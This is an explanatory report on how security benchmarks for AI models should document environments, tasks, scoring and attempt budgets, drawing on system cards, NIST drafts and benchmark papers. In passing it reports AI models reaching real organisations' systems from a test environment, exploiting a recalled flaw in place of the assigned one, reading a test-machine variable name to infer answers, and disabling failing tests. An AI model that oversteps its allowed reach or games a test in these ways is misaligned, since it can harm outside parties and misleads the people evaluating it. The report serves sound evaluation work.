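# Documentation standards for security benchmarks: what to disclose about environments, tasks and scoring

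## What a security benchmark is and what model and system cards say about it

A security benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that measures how well an AI system attacks, defends or withstands attack. AI companies run these benchmarks before releasing a model and publish the scores, usually in a long release document called a system card. A score depends on the model, but also on the machines and software used in the test, the help the model received and the number of tries it had. Documentation standards are conventions about which of these details the company or the benchmark's developers should disclose.

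OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, OpenAI gave the model the source code, a short description of the bug, the patch that fixes it and a set of debugging tools. Success meant arbitrary code execution (the attacker can run any program on the target). The model had five attempts at each vulnerability and one success earned full credit, so a score of 100% does not mean that every attempt succeeded. OpenAI adds that the score may be too high, because some of the vulnerabilities may have been in the model's training data.

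Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a result on the same benchmark that looks much weaker: Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Anthropic counted each run separately, whereas OpenAI counted the best outcome of five. If a model had a 54% chance of success on every run, independently of the others, it would succeed at least once in five runs with probability 1 − 0.46⁵, or about 98%. Most of the gap between 54% and 100% could therefore come from the counting method. The calculation does not show that the two models are equal, because real success rates vary and a model may fail all five runs on a hard vulnerability. Both companies also use a metric called "Cap Percent" or "Cap%" for the share of intermediate goals that a model reaches, but OpenAI pools five attempts and Anthropic takes three at random.

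### The parts of a benchmark

A capture-the-flag task is a hacking exercise that the player solves by recovering a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. For example, a web shop might run on a single machine and put whatever visitors type into its login form straight into a database query. A visitor who types a fragment of database code instead of a username can make the database return the administrator's record, which contains the flag. The task consists of the goal, which is to find the flag, and the information the AI system is given at the start, which is the shop's address. A hint that the login form is weak would make it a different and easier task.

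The environment includes everything the system can act on or reach: the shop's machine, the version of its database software, the files and accounts on it, any simulated defender, and the network. If the exercise comes from a public competition, someone has probably posted a solution, and a system with internet access can look it up. The people running a test do not always know what their environment allows. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, recounts Anthropic's disclosure that models reached real organisations' systems from a third party's capture-the-flag environment, which had live internet access although the prompt described an offline simulation.

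A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness (or scaffold), which is software that gives the model its prompts and tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the output, manages its memory and controls when the run ends. In the web shop, a harness that cuts long outputs short might remove the line that contains the flag.

The scoring rule turns what happened in a run into a result. For the shop, a program compares the string that the system submits with the true flag. This check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure how the system found the flag, so a system that finds it in a forgotten backup file gets the same mark as one that attacks the login form. Some benchmark builders therefore add a judge, often another language model, which reads the record of the run. Others award partial credit. ExploitBench, for example, sets 16 checkpoints between reaching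 the faulty code and running a program of the attacker's choice, and a program verifies each one.

The last element is the attempt budget, which is the number of tries, steps, tokens, hours or dollars the system may use on each task. A reader also needs to know which tasks the tester ran. Cybench, a public benchmark, has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, but the 100% score in Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers only 35 of them because of infrastructure constraints, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber results.

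### The main kinds of security benchmark

In an attack task, a system has to find or exploit a flaw in one target. In ExploitGym, a large example, the system receives a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has to develop these into a working attack. Siddik counts 898 tasks in the benchmark, while Anthropic and OpenAI both count 869. The benchmark presumably changed between versions, but neither company explains the difference in its account of the test.

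A cyber range is a simulated network in which the AI system must chain many steps together, for instance by breaking into one machine and using the passwords it finds there to reach the next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs such ranges. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's end-to-end attack simulations. A range requires more documentation than a single web shop because every machine, account and defender can make the attack easier or harder.

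In defence tasks, the model repairs software instead of attacking it. Compagna (2026), writing for the security vendor Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks. The model's code met the functional standard in 59.8% of them and the security standard in 19.0%. Quoting only the larger figure would give readers a very different idea of how well the model repairs software.

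In the remaining kind of test, the AI system is itself the target. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help it should refuse, and a prompt injection is a malicious instruction in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page. A larger attempt budget lowers the score in these tests because the attacker makes the attempts. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, the model succeeds at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. A model that withstands 99% of single attacks would withstand a series of 100 independent ones with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a reader can learn very little from a resistance score without knowing the attacker's budget. Anthropic gives its automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model and lets it rewind a conversation to try a different approach.

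Siddik cautions against comparing scores even among benchmarks of offensive skill, since their tasks, harnesses and criteria for success all differ.

### Model cards, datasheets and the two meanings of "system card"

The documents in which companies now publish these scores descend from a much shorter form. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers accompany each released model with a record of one to two pages. They had in mind classifiers whose errors fall unevenly on different groups of people, and their worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a scorer of toxic comments. The paper, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, set out nine sections:

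- Model details: who developed the model, its date, version, type and licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the performance measures, any decision thresholds, and the method for estimating uncertainty.
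- Evaluation data: the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing.
- Training data: the same information where possible, or a minimum where it is proprietary.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, risks and harms, and steps to reduce them.
- Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, gaps in the testing and advice on use.

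Mitchell and colleagues use "environment" in this list to mean conditions such as poor light or humid air around a camera. A smile detector takes a picture and returns an answer without tools, a network or a budget of steps, and the template does not cover them. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) complain that model cards treat evaluation as secondary. They propose a newer format for evaluations themselves, as do Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) in *EvalCards*. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term, and wanted third-party audits alongside the cards.

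A few months before model cards, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) made a similar proposal for data, based on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several carry over well to a security benchmark, such as whether the dataset relies on outside resources, whether those will stay constant over time, and what errors the dataset contains. Gebru and colleagues also hoped that a researcher without access to a dataset could use the answers to reconstruct it, which matters a good deal when a benchmark's builders cannot release the original. They did not offer a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains or that it measures what it should.

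"System card" has two meanings. In research proposals, it is a document about a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses the term for the scorecard from a formal audit, for example of software that assesses credit risk. The paper arranges 56 criteria in a grid, with rows for data, model, code and system and columns for development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product interact and that a model card alone does not capture it.

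AI laboratories use "system card" to mean the report a developer publishes with a new model, covering tests, safeguards and the release decision, and the term has that meaning here. Developers write the cards themselves, rather than auditors, and there is no common template. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a change log, and the company corrected a set of health scores within three weeks of publication after finding a misconfigured test.

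### One cyber section in detail

Anthropic's September 2026 card describes one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1, for the general public, has safeguards that block much offensive security work, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones. Anthropic states that it ran the capability tests on Mythos 5.1 through its API with safeguards off. The scores therefore show what the underlying model can do, not what the public would get from Fable 5.1. The card's section on these tests covers four attack benchmarks in some detail, though the level of detail varies.

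| Benchmark | Conditions in the text | Conditions missing from the text |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 V8 vulnerabilities; mitigations on; the benchmark authors' harness; 300 turns; five trials per vulnerability, with and without prompts to keep trying | Token or cost limit |
| OSS-Fuzz (internal) | About 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects; fully patched software; no clues about the target; five grades | Harness; trials per target; limit on turns, time or tokens |
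| Firefox 147 | 50 categories of crash; JavaScript engine in a container, without the browser's sandbox; five trials each; three grades | Harness; limit on turns, time or tokens |
| ExploitGym | 869 tasks; limits of two and six hours; secret flag plus a judge model | Harness; attempts per task; whether mitigations were on |

The text does not state whether the environment had internet access for any of the four. It also gives no reasoning effort settings, although the summary of the Mythos Preview card lists them for that model's tests. ExploitGym's tasks can run with or without standard mitigations, the defences that make a memory error harder to exploit. The last row omits this setting, which affects how hard the test was. OpenAI ran an offline version of ExploitGym and capped tokens instead of hours. The two companies' ExploitGym results therefore have no common budget, and the published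 text does not give enough information to convert one into the other.

Two smaller problems make Anthropic's results harder to compare across models. On OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic reports the top grade on 17 "targets" for Mythos 5.1 and in 13 and 4 "trials" for two earlier models. Without the number of trials per target, a reader cannot tell whether these are the same unit. On ExploitGym, the model that took the test also judges whether its exploit used the intended vulnerability. Anthropic discloses this and notes that experts' audits support the judging method, but each model in the comparison still has a different judge, so the scoring rule changes with the model being tested.

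### Replication, validation, validity and contamination

Replication means rerunning a test from its documentation and materials to see whether the result recurs. The rerun has to match the original in details such as the grader. When OpenAI ran SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines, it judged the public grader inaccurate and added an AI agent to analyse each result, so rerunning the benchmark with only the public grader would not replicate OpenAI's test.

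In external validation, people who neither built the benchmark nor made the tested system check a result. They can rerun the evaluation or examine the records of the original runs. Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of its evaluations in-house. Outside firms also test models before release, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports one such test. But a firm that writes its own tasks is independent only of the model's developer, so someone else would have to check the tasks.

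External validity is the degree to which a result holds in real conditions. A result can be replicated every time and still lack it. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials (98%) on Firefox 147, but the target was the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that protects a real user. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of its single challenges in network attack simulation, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

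Contamination occurs when a system has access to a test's tasks or answers before or during the test, which raises its score without raising its ability. In a clear case that OpenAI describes from ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability in its task, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and exploited that instead. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training data ended. The score fell from 100% to 39% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. Contamination probably explains part of the fall, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder. The two scores may also follow different rules, because OpenAI describes the second as a rate of code execution, which may not be how the 100% was scored.

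Answers can also leak from the environment. In a biology test, OpenAI found that early versions of its model had used a variable name on the test machine, which included "single_true", to work out how many correct answers to expect.

A benchmark's builders cannot maximise all of these qualities together. Bordes and colleagues note that a private test set keeps models from training on the answers but limits reproducibility, and attackers could also use a working attack environment. There are four positions on what to disclose. The most demanding is that whoever publishes a score should release enough of the tasks, environment, harness and scoring rule for others to run the test again. A more modest proposal is a standard card that gives the same facts in the same order for every benchmark and every run. Others would keep the environment closed and let vetted outsiders check the results, arguing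 that publication spoils the test and may help attackers. The fourth position is that documentation should stay voluntary, because compulsory forms take time, go out of date quickly and may produce paperwork that nobody uses.

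## The case for publishing enough to run the test again

People can interpret a benchmark score only if they know how the test was run. A system that scored 60% on a set of hacking tasks may have attacked fully patched machines with one try per task, or it may have had the source code, a description of every flaw and ten tries. Supporters of full publication argue that if nobody else can reproduce a score, readers can't know what test produced it. They want the publisher to release the test's materials, or a description exact enough to rebuild them, so that an outsider with access to the same model could run the test and get roughly the same result.

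The case for publishing these details holds even if AI companies and benchmark builders are honest, because honest builders overlook their own mistakes and different builders make different choices. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) complain in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that existing security benchmarks each use their own methods, environments and metrics, which makes consistent comparison difficult. In their own attack-and-defence exercises, the pairing of model and harness changed results by up to 2.6 times, so naming only the model and the benchmark leaves much of the experiment undescribed.

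### The DARPA intrusion-detection tests

Security researchers had a version of this argument about 25 years ago. In 1998 and 1999 the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored tests of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the tests by simulating the network of an air force base, generating weeks of artificial everyday traffic and inserting attacks. It counted how many attacks each system caught and how many false alarms each raised. The laboratory also released the data, which researchers used for years.

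In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh argued that readers could not tell what the results meant. The laboratory said its artificial traffic resembled the traffic at real bases, but it did not document how it had generated that traffic or show that the resemblance was close enough. This matters most for false alarms, because real networks carry many malformed packets from faulty software, and these can set off a detector. If the simulated traffic was cleaner than real traffic, the systems would raise fewer false alarms in the test than in use, and nobody outside the laboratory could estimate how many fewer. McHugh thought a detailed account of the laboratory's procedures might resolve some of the problems, but that others would remain.

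Mahoney and Chan (2003) examined the 1999 data and found that the simulation had left an accidental pattern in the time-to-live field, a counter in each packet's header. The counter stood at 126 or 253 in attack packets and at 127 or 254 in nearly all ordinary ones. A detector could score well by reading that one number, but it would be useless on a real network. Mahoney and Chan could find the flaw because the laboratory had released the traffic. However, the release alone did not make the test valid, because the useless detector would get the same excellent score on every rerun. Outsiders still have to examine published data to find such flaws.

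### What to disclose

The table lists what an outsider would need to rerun a security benchmark. Some items describe the benchmark itself and others describe a particular run, and the proposals for standard cards have to account for this difference.

| Part | Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Images and versions | Machine images, or build instructions with exact version numbers |
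| | Network reach | Every address the system could contact, including the internet |
| | Credentials and hints | Accounts, source code, bug descriptions and the full prompt |
| | Active defences | Exploit mitigations, monitoring, and what a simulated defender does |
| | Resets | What the tester restores between attempts; whether runs share machines |
| Tasks | Source | Competition, real vulnerability or new invention |
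| | Selection | Number of candidates, rules for dropping them, tasks the tester skipped |
| | Difficulty | Method of rating, with human solving times if they exist |
| | Proof of solvability | A reference solution that works in the released environment |
| | Publication dates | When each task, and the first solution to it, became public |
| Scoring | Success condition | The exact check, and how many answers the system may submit |
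| | Partial credit | Checkpoints and their weights |
| | Judge | Model, version, prompt, and agreement with human markers |
| | Refusals and crashes | How many there were, and whether they count as failures |
| | Unintended solutions | How the tester looks for them, how many there were, whether they count |
| Run | Model and harness | Model version, provider, reasoning effort, safeguards, harness code |
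| | Attempt budget | Attempts, turns, tokens, time or cost per task, and how attempts combine |

### Environment

Software environments can change even when nobody intends it. Suppose the builders of the web shop in the earlier example publish instructions that install "the current version" of the database program. Someone who follows the instructions a year later may get a version released after the maintainers fixed the flaw. The attack then fails, and the second tester reports a lower score for the same model. Builders can prevent this by publishing a frozen image of the machine or by fixing every version number.

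*Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) applies the frozen-image approach to a defence benchmark. An AI agent answers questions about an invented company's accounts, permissions and settings, for example which users lack a second login factor. Real companies keep this kind of data private, so researchers have had no common environment to test on, a problem Engelberg and colleagues call the "environment data gap". Every agent investigates the same read-only snapshot. In one version the agent writes database queries, and in another it uses the software vendors' own tools against an emulator that answers from the snapshot and logs each request. Engelberg and colleagues argue that reproducibility comes from freezing or recording the target, whichever interface the agent uses.

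If a benchmark report omits what network access the system had, readers can miss errors that make the score too high or too low. A system with internet access may find a published solution. If access is blocked, the harness may be unable to install a tool that the task requires, and readers will mistake the failure for a lack of skill.

The credentials and hints given to a model determine which skill a test measures. The patches that OpenAI supplied for ExploitBench show where each fault is, while Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gave the model no clues. Both tests are reasonable, but ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known bug into an attack, and the OSS-Fuzz test measures whether it can find a bug at all. In a cyber range, giving the model an account on an internal machine also changes what is measured, because the model no longer needs to break in from outside.

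If a range has no active defences, an attacker can also be noisy without consequence. A system that tries ten thousand passwords would lock accounts and alert the staff at a well-run company, but in an undefended range it gets in. Stating that the range "included monitoring" adds little, because it leaves unclear whether the monitoring could stop an attack or only record it.

If a system has several attempts and the tester does not restore the machine after a failure, the next attempt may begin with a useful file or a crashed service left over from the previous one. The attempts are then no longer independent, so the usual formulas for combining them give wrong answers.

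### Tasks

Scores reported under the name Cybench can cover different sets of tasks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues include 38 of its 40 tasks in their collection, and Anthropic's 100% score for Claude Mythos Preview covers 35. If the model had attempted the other five, its score on the full set would have been between 87.5% and 100%. Infrastructure constraints are a plausible reason for leaving tasks out, but a tester can also raise a score by dropping tasks after seeing the results. Readers can judge the omissions if the report lists the missing tasks and explains why each was left out. Benchmark builders can introduce the opposite bias if, to keep the benchmark hard, they remove every task that a particular existing model solves. That model will then score lower than a new model of equal ability.

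In tests where the AI system is the target, the attacks take the place of the tasks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, said in February 2026 that organisations test for jailbreaks with different informal collections of attacks, so their results are hard to reproduce. It recommends classifying attacks by how they manipulate the model, documenting each attack's parameters, and recording the rules for choosing among variants. If a company reports only that its model resisted 95% of jailbreaks, readers can't tell which attacks it chose, and that figure would be easy to reach with old, well-known ones.

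The source and dates of the tasks help readers judge the risk of contamination. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to disclose when they created a dataset. For security tasks a single date is not enough, because a benchmark from 2026 may contain competition exercises from 2022 whose solutions have been online ever since. A reader has to compare each task's date with the model's training cutoff. OpenAI needed such dates to build its newer version of ExploitBench.

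A score of 50% may mean that a system solved the easy half, so readers also need some measure of difficulty. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues sort tasks into five levels, from exercises for beginners and high school students to those for elite specialists. Such labels depend on who assigns them. Cybench uses the time the first human team took to solve each task in the original competition, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. These times are easier to check than labels, although they depend on who entered the competition.

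Some tasks are impossible, for instance because a service fails to start or the flag is missing. If four of 40 tasks are broken, no system can score above 90%, and readers may mistake the shortfall for a limit of the model. The best evidence that a task is solvable is a reference solution that anyone can run in the released environment.

### Scoring

Two people who read the record of the same run should be able to give it the same score. When the task is to find a flag, the success condition has to include the number of answers a system may submit, since a system with unlimited submissions can guess a short flag. When the task is to write an exploit, the success condition has to distinguish crashing the target from taking control of it.

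Partial credit can make very different results look alike. A system that gets halfway through each of 40 tasks averages 50%. So does a system that finishes 20 tasks and makes no progress on the others, but only the second has broken into anything. A builder who awards partial credit should therefore also publish the number of complete solutions.

How refusals are counted can change a score by a similar amount. Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 tasks, fails ten and refuses the other ten. It scores 50% if refusals count as failures and 67% if they are left out. The lower figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get from the model, while the higher one is a rough guide to its underlying ability, though the refused tasks may not be typical. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document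 by the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get round them.

Benchmarks also need a rule for handling crashes in the test infrastructure. A tester may want to rerun failed attempts in case a machine was at fault, but rerunning every failure and no successes effectively gives the model a second attempt at every task it failed.

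When a language model acts as judge, the documentation has to identify it as exactly as the system being tested. ISED asks for its version and its prompt. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) warns that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which breaks the evaluation. The alliance, a US civil rights group, met this difficulty when it tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. A replacement judge may mark more strictly or more leniently, so old and new scores are not comparable until someone has run both judges on the same records. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the judge's logs and to compare its marks with those of humans on a representative sample. Engelberg and colleagues give their judge models fixed rubrics, add a program that checks the structure of each answer,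 and report the criteria separately so that readers can see which results depend on a judge model.

Unintended solutions are the hardest item to settle in advance. Examples from the International Network include a model finding benchmark answers online, disabling a test that its code fails, and discovering a solution file that the builders left in the environment. Some shortcuts arguably should count in security work, since a real attacker would use a forgotten backup. A solution file is different because it exists only in the test. Whichever shortcuts the tester counts, the report should state the rule and the number of runs it affected, so that readers who disagree can recalculate the score.

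### Attempts and sampling error

If a system has a 0.3 probability of succeeding on each attempt at a task, its expected score with one attempt per task is 30%. With five independent attempts and credit for the best one, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five attempts have to succeed, it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The system is equally capable in all three cases. An attacker may need only one success, while a company that relies on an AI system to defend its network would care more about whether it succeeds every time.

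Readers who know the number of attempts still can't always convert one score into another. The figure of 83% assumes that every task has the same chance of success. A system that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 30% with one attempt and 30% with five. An expected single-attempt score of 30% is therefore compatible with any expected best-of-five score between 30% and 83%, depending on how the successes are spread over the tasks. To see how they are spread, a reader needs the outcome of each attempt at each task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that this matters in practice, because users of a system that fails on the same tasks every time can find the cause or keep the system away from those tasks, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

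The number of tasks limits what a score can show. Suppose that two systems take a benchmark of 40 tasks and score 60% and 50%. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind of problem that interests the reader, and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is smaller than one standard error. A 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −12 to +32 points, so the system with the lower score may well be the better one. With about 190 tasks, a gap of this size would just reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

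Results for individual tasks help here as well, because both systems took the same test. One solved 24 tasks and the other 20. The first may have solved everything the second did, plus four more. If the two were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same system one time in eight, so that result would be weak evidence of a difference. Alternatively, the first may have solved 14 tasks that the second missed, and missed ten that the second solved. Equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. A reader who has only the totals cannot tell which of these happened.

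ISED proposes reporting a confidence interval with almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. NIST, the US standards institute, goes further in AI 800-3, which recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation. NIST illustrated the approach with 22 language models on three general benchmarks, none of them about security.

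### NIST's draft and related guidance

NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on how to run and report benchmarks. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the draft, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft, describes the practices as preliminary. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. It covers setting objectives, choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

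The comment from Princeton University goes through the draft practice by practice. NIST asks evaluators to document the test settings, including the number of trials per task, and to track results over time. When analysing results, they should quantify uncertainty and recognise that it comes from both the variation in a model's answers between runs and the sample of tasks. Running more trials reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. When reporting, evaluators should consider giving results for individual items alongside the totals, and should qualify their claims. NIST also recommends releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, but classes this as an emerging practice.

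The NIST draft notes that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format or conditions in the task environment, which can shift results at random or in one direction. The standard error of 11 points in the example above does not include these effects. If two laboratories test two models in environments that differ in undisclosed ways, the gap between the models' scores is more uncertain than the standard error indicates, and the extra uncertainty cannot be calculated from the scores.

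The public comments that are easy to find mostly ask NIST for additions. Princeton's researchers want reliability to be a separate objective. They ran 14 leading models more than 500 times, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved only marginally among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy had risen steadily. They also want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for judging safety, because a final score does not show what an agent did to reach it. NFHA and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups ask for tests of discrimination and documented plans for replacing a judge model. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers and certifiers, who may have no technical training, increasingly rely on evaluation results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST said it did not plan to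 publish the feedback, so this account may omit the views of AI companies.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. In early December 2026, the news list of the NIST centre, now called CAISSI, included no final version. This is weak evidence, because the list did not include the January draft either. The centre has meanwhile started work on other evaluation guidance under a new series number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, opened comments on a draft numbered SP 2400-801. In the title, "SI" stands for superintelligence and "uplift" means the help a system gives its users.

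The International Network's best-practice document openly builds on the NIST draft. The UK's AI Security Institute announced the document's completion on 23 July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document's agreement with the NIST draft should not count as independent support, since NIST reports that the network's preliminary consensus already reflected CAISI's work. The network is more specific than most about records, telling evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code.

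Its scope is a serious limitation for security benchmarks, however. The document excludes tests of agents that use tools over many steps, which rules out most attack tasks and all cyber ranges. It also excludes tests of safeguards, including jailbreaks. The network says many of its practices apply to agents anyway, but it refers readers elsewhere for how to design harnesses and configure test environments. Some of its advice also fits small benchmarks badly. It suggests that evaluators adjust their prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and keep the other 20% to 30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, that leaves 8 to 12 for the final score, and a score of 50% on ten tasks has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The network does call these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more.

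One work it refers readers to, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu and colleagues (2025), comes closer to the needs of security testing. The first part of its three-part checklist covers task validity, which means that a system can solve a task if, and only if, it has the skill in question. Builders should fix the versions of tools, clear leftover data between runs, keep the answers out of the system's reach, and confirm that each task is solvable, ideally with an automatic reference solution. The second part covers outcome validity, which means that a pass indicates success. The third covers reporting, including open code, statistical uncertainty, known flaws and the scores of trivial systems.

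Testing trivial systems is an easy and effective check. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In some tasks the correct outcome is to leave the booking database unchanged, and the scoring rule could not distinguish a correct refusal from an empty reply. They also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on real web vulnerabilities that members of the same group had built, and reduced its overestimate of performance by 33%. This is good evidence that the checklist is useful, since the builders already knew their benchmark well. However, a benchmark can be fully documented and still have a faulty scoring rule.

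### When the model has changed

Critics can reply that exact replication is often impossible. Most of the strongest models run on their developers' servers, and the developers update and withdraw them. The International Network describes further obstacles. Providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, and a configuration error can degrade its answers without obviously changing the average score. Answers also vary at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words, partly because of how providers batch requests. Another tester could therefore follow perfect documentation and still get a different score.

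This objection is sound against the demand that outsiders repeat a run, which means putting the same model through the same test and expecting the same score within sampling error. It is much weaker against repeating a method, which means applying the same environment, tasks, harness and scoring rule to whatever models are available now. ISED covers both by asking evaluators to enable replication, where feasible, of an evaluation "or the methods it employs".

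Repeating a test's method can show whether the tasks are solvable, whether the scoring rule rewards the right behaviour, and whether newer models do better under the same conditions, though it cannot confirm that a model which no longer exists once scored 60%. Mahoney and Chan did not need any of the original detectors to find the fault in the DARPA data. Builders and testers do not control a provider's servers, but they can preserve nearly everything needed to repeat the method.

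When a model is no longer available, outsiders can still rescore its old runs if they have the transcripts. Researchers at Princeton University used a language model to check transcripts of customer service tasks against a set of rules, and found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores had not revealed. In a hacking test, an outsider could use transcripts to see whether a flag came from the intended attack or from a file left behind by mistake. Transcripts would not show how the model would have behaved with a different prompt or in a corrected environment.

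Testers can also include a model with public weights as a control, since anyone can keep a copy and run it with the same software years later. If the control's results in a rebuilt environment differ from the original results by more than chance would explain, something in the environment or the harness has probably changed, and a new score for a commercial model is not comparable with the old one. Testers would have to run the control several times on each task, because a single pass over 40 tasks would reveal only large changes.

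Replication also costs money, and the International Network leaves open whether it is good practice to run a version of a test that uses less computing power. An outsider may be able to afford only one attempt per task where the developer made five. If the developer has published the result of every attempt, the outsider can work out what the original score would have been with one attempt and make a fair comparison. This isn't possible if the developer has published only the best of the five results.

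## A standard card for evaluation suites

Most people who read a benchmark score will never rerun the test. A company choosing an AI system to review its code, or an official judging how dangerous a new model is, mainly needs to know whether two scores came from comparable tests. Supporters of a standard card think a common format serves these readers better than complete openness. Suppose two laboratories each release every file of their cyber ranges. A reader who wanted to know whether either range had internet access would have to search two sets of configuration files that follow different conventions. Standard cards would put the answer in the same field of two short documents, and a laboratory could fill in that field even if it kept the range private.

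Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and sorted the problems into three groups. Reproducibility problems are missing details about method. Accessibility problems make results hard to find or understand, and accountability problems leave outsiders without the evidence to assess a risk or a way to challenge a claim. Releasing code mainly helps with reproducibility. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluation Cards* that inconsistent reporting causes little trouble for the producers of evaluations, because the people who have to make decisions with the results bear the burden.

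### From model card to benchmark card

Mitchell and colleagues wrote the nine sections of the model card for classifiers, but each has a reasonable counterpart for a security benchmark.

| Model card | Benchmark card | Example for a cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Benchmark details | Builder, version, licence, funders, contact |
| Intended use | Claims a score can and cannot support | Evidence about attacks from inside a small office network, not about breaking in from outside |
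| Factors | Environment conditions | Defenders on or off; starting account; internet access |
| Metrics | Scoring rule | Captured flag; checkpoints; how attempts combine |
| Evaluation data | Tasks | Source, selection, dates, difficulty |
| Training data | Development of the tasks | Models and people that tried early versions; tasks the builders then dropped |
| Quantitative analyses | Reference results | Scores of human testers and of an agent that does nothing |
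| Ethical considerations | Hazards of release and use | Whether the attack works on real systems; how to contain the range |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known defects and unintended solutions | A blind spot in the monitor; a leftover file that contains the flag |

The intended use of a benchmark is to support a claim, whereas a model's is to do a job, such as finding smiles in photographs. A benchmark's card should therefore list the claims that a good score would justify and those it would not. Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, for instance, left out the browser's sandbox, so its card should state that a good score does not show that a model can take over a user's computer. This would help a journalist who has seen only the 98% score.

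In a benchmark card, factors become environment conditions. For a cyber range, the obvious ones are the defenders and the attacker's initial access. Two settings of each give four versions of the task, and a model may do well in three and fail in the fourth. Few testers will pay to run all four, but the card can at least list which conditions they are free to change, so they know which settings to report.

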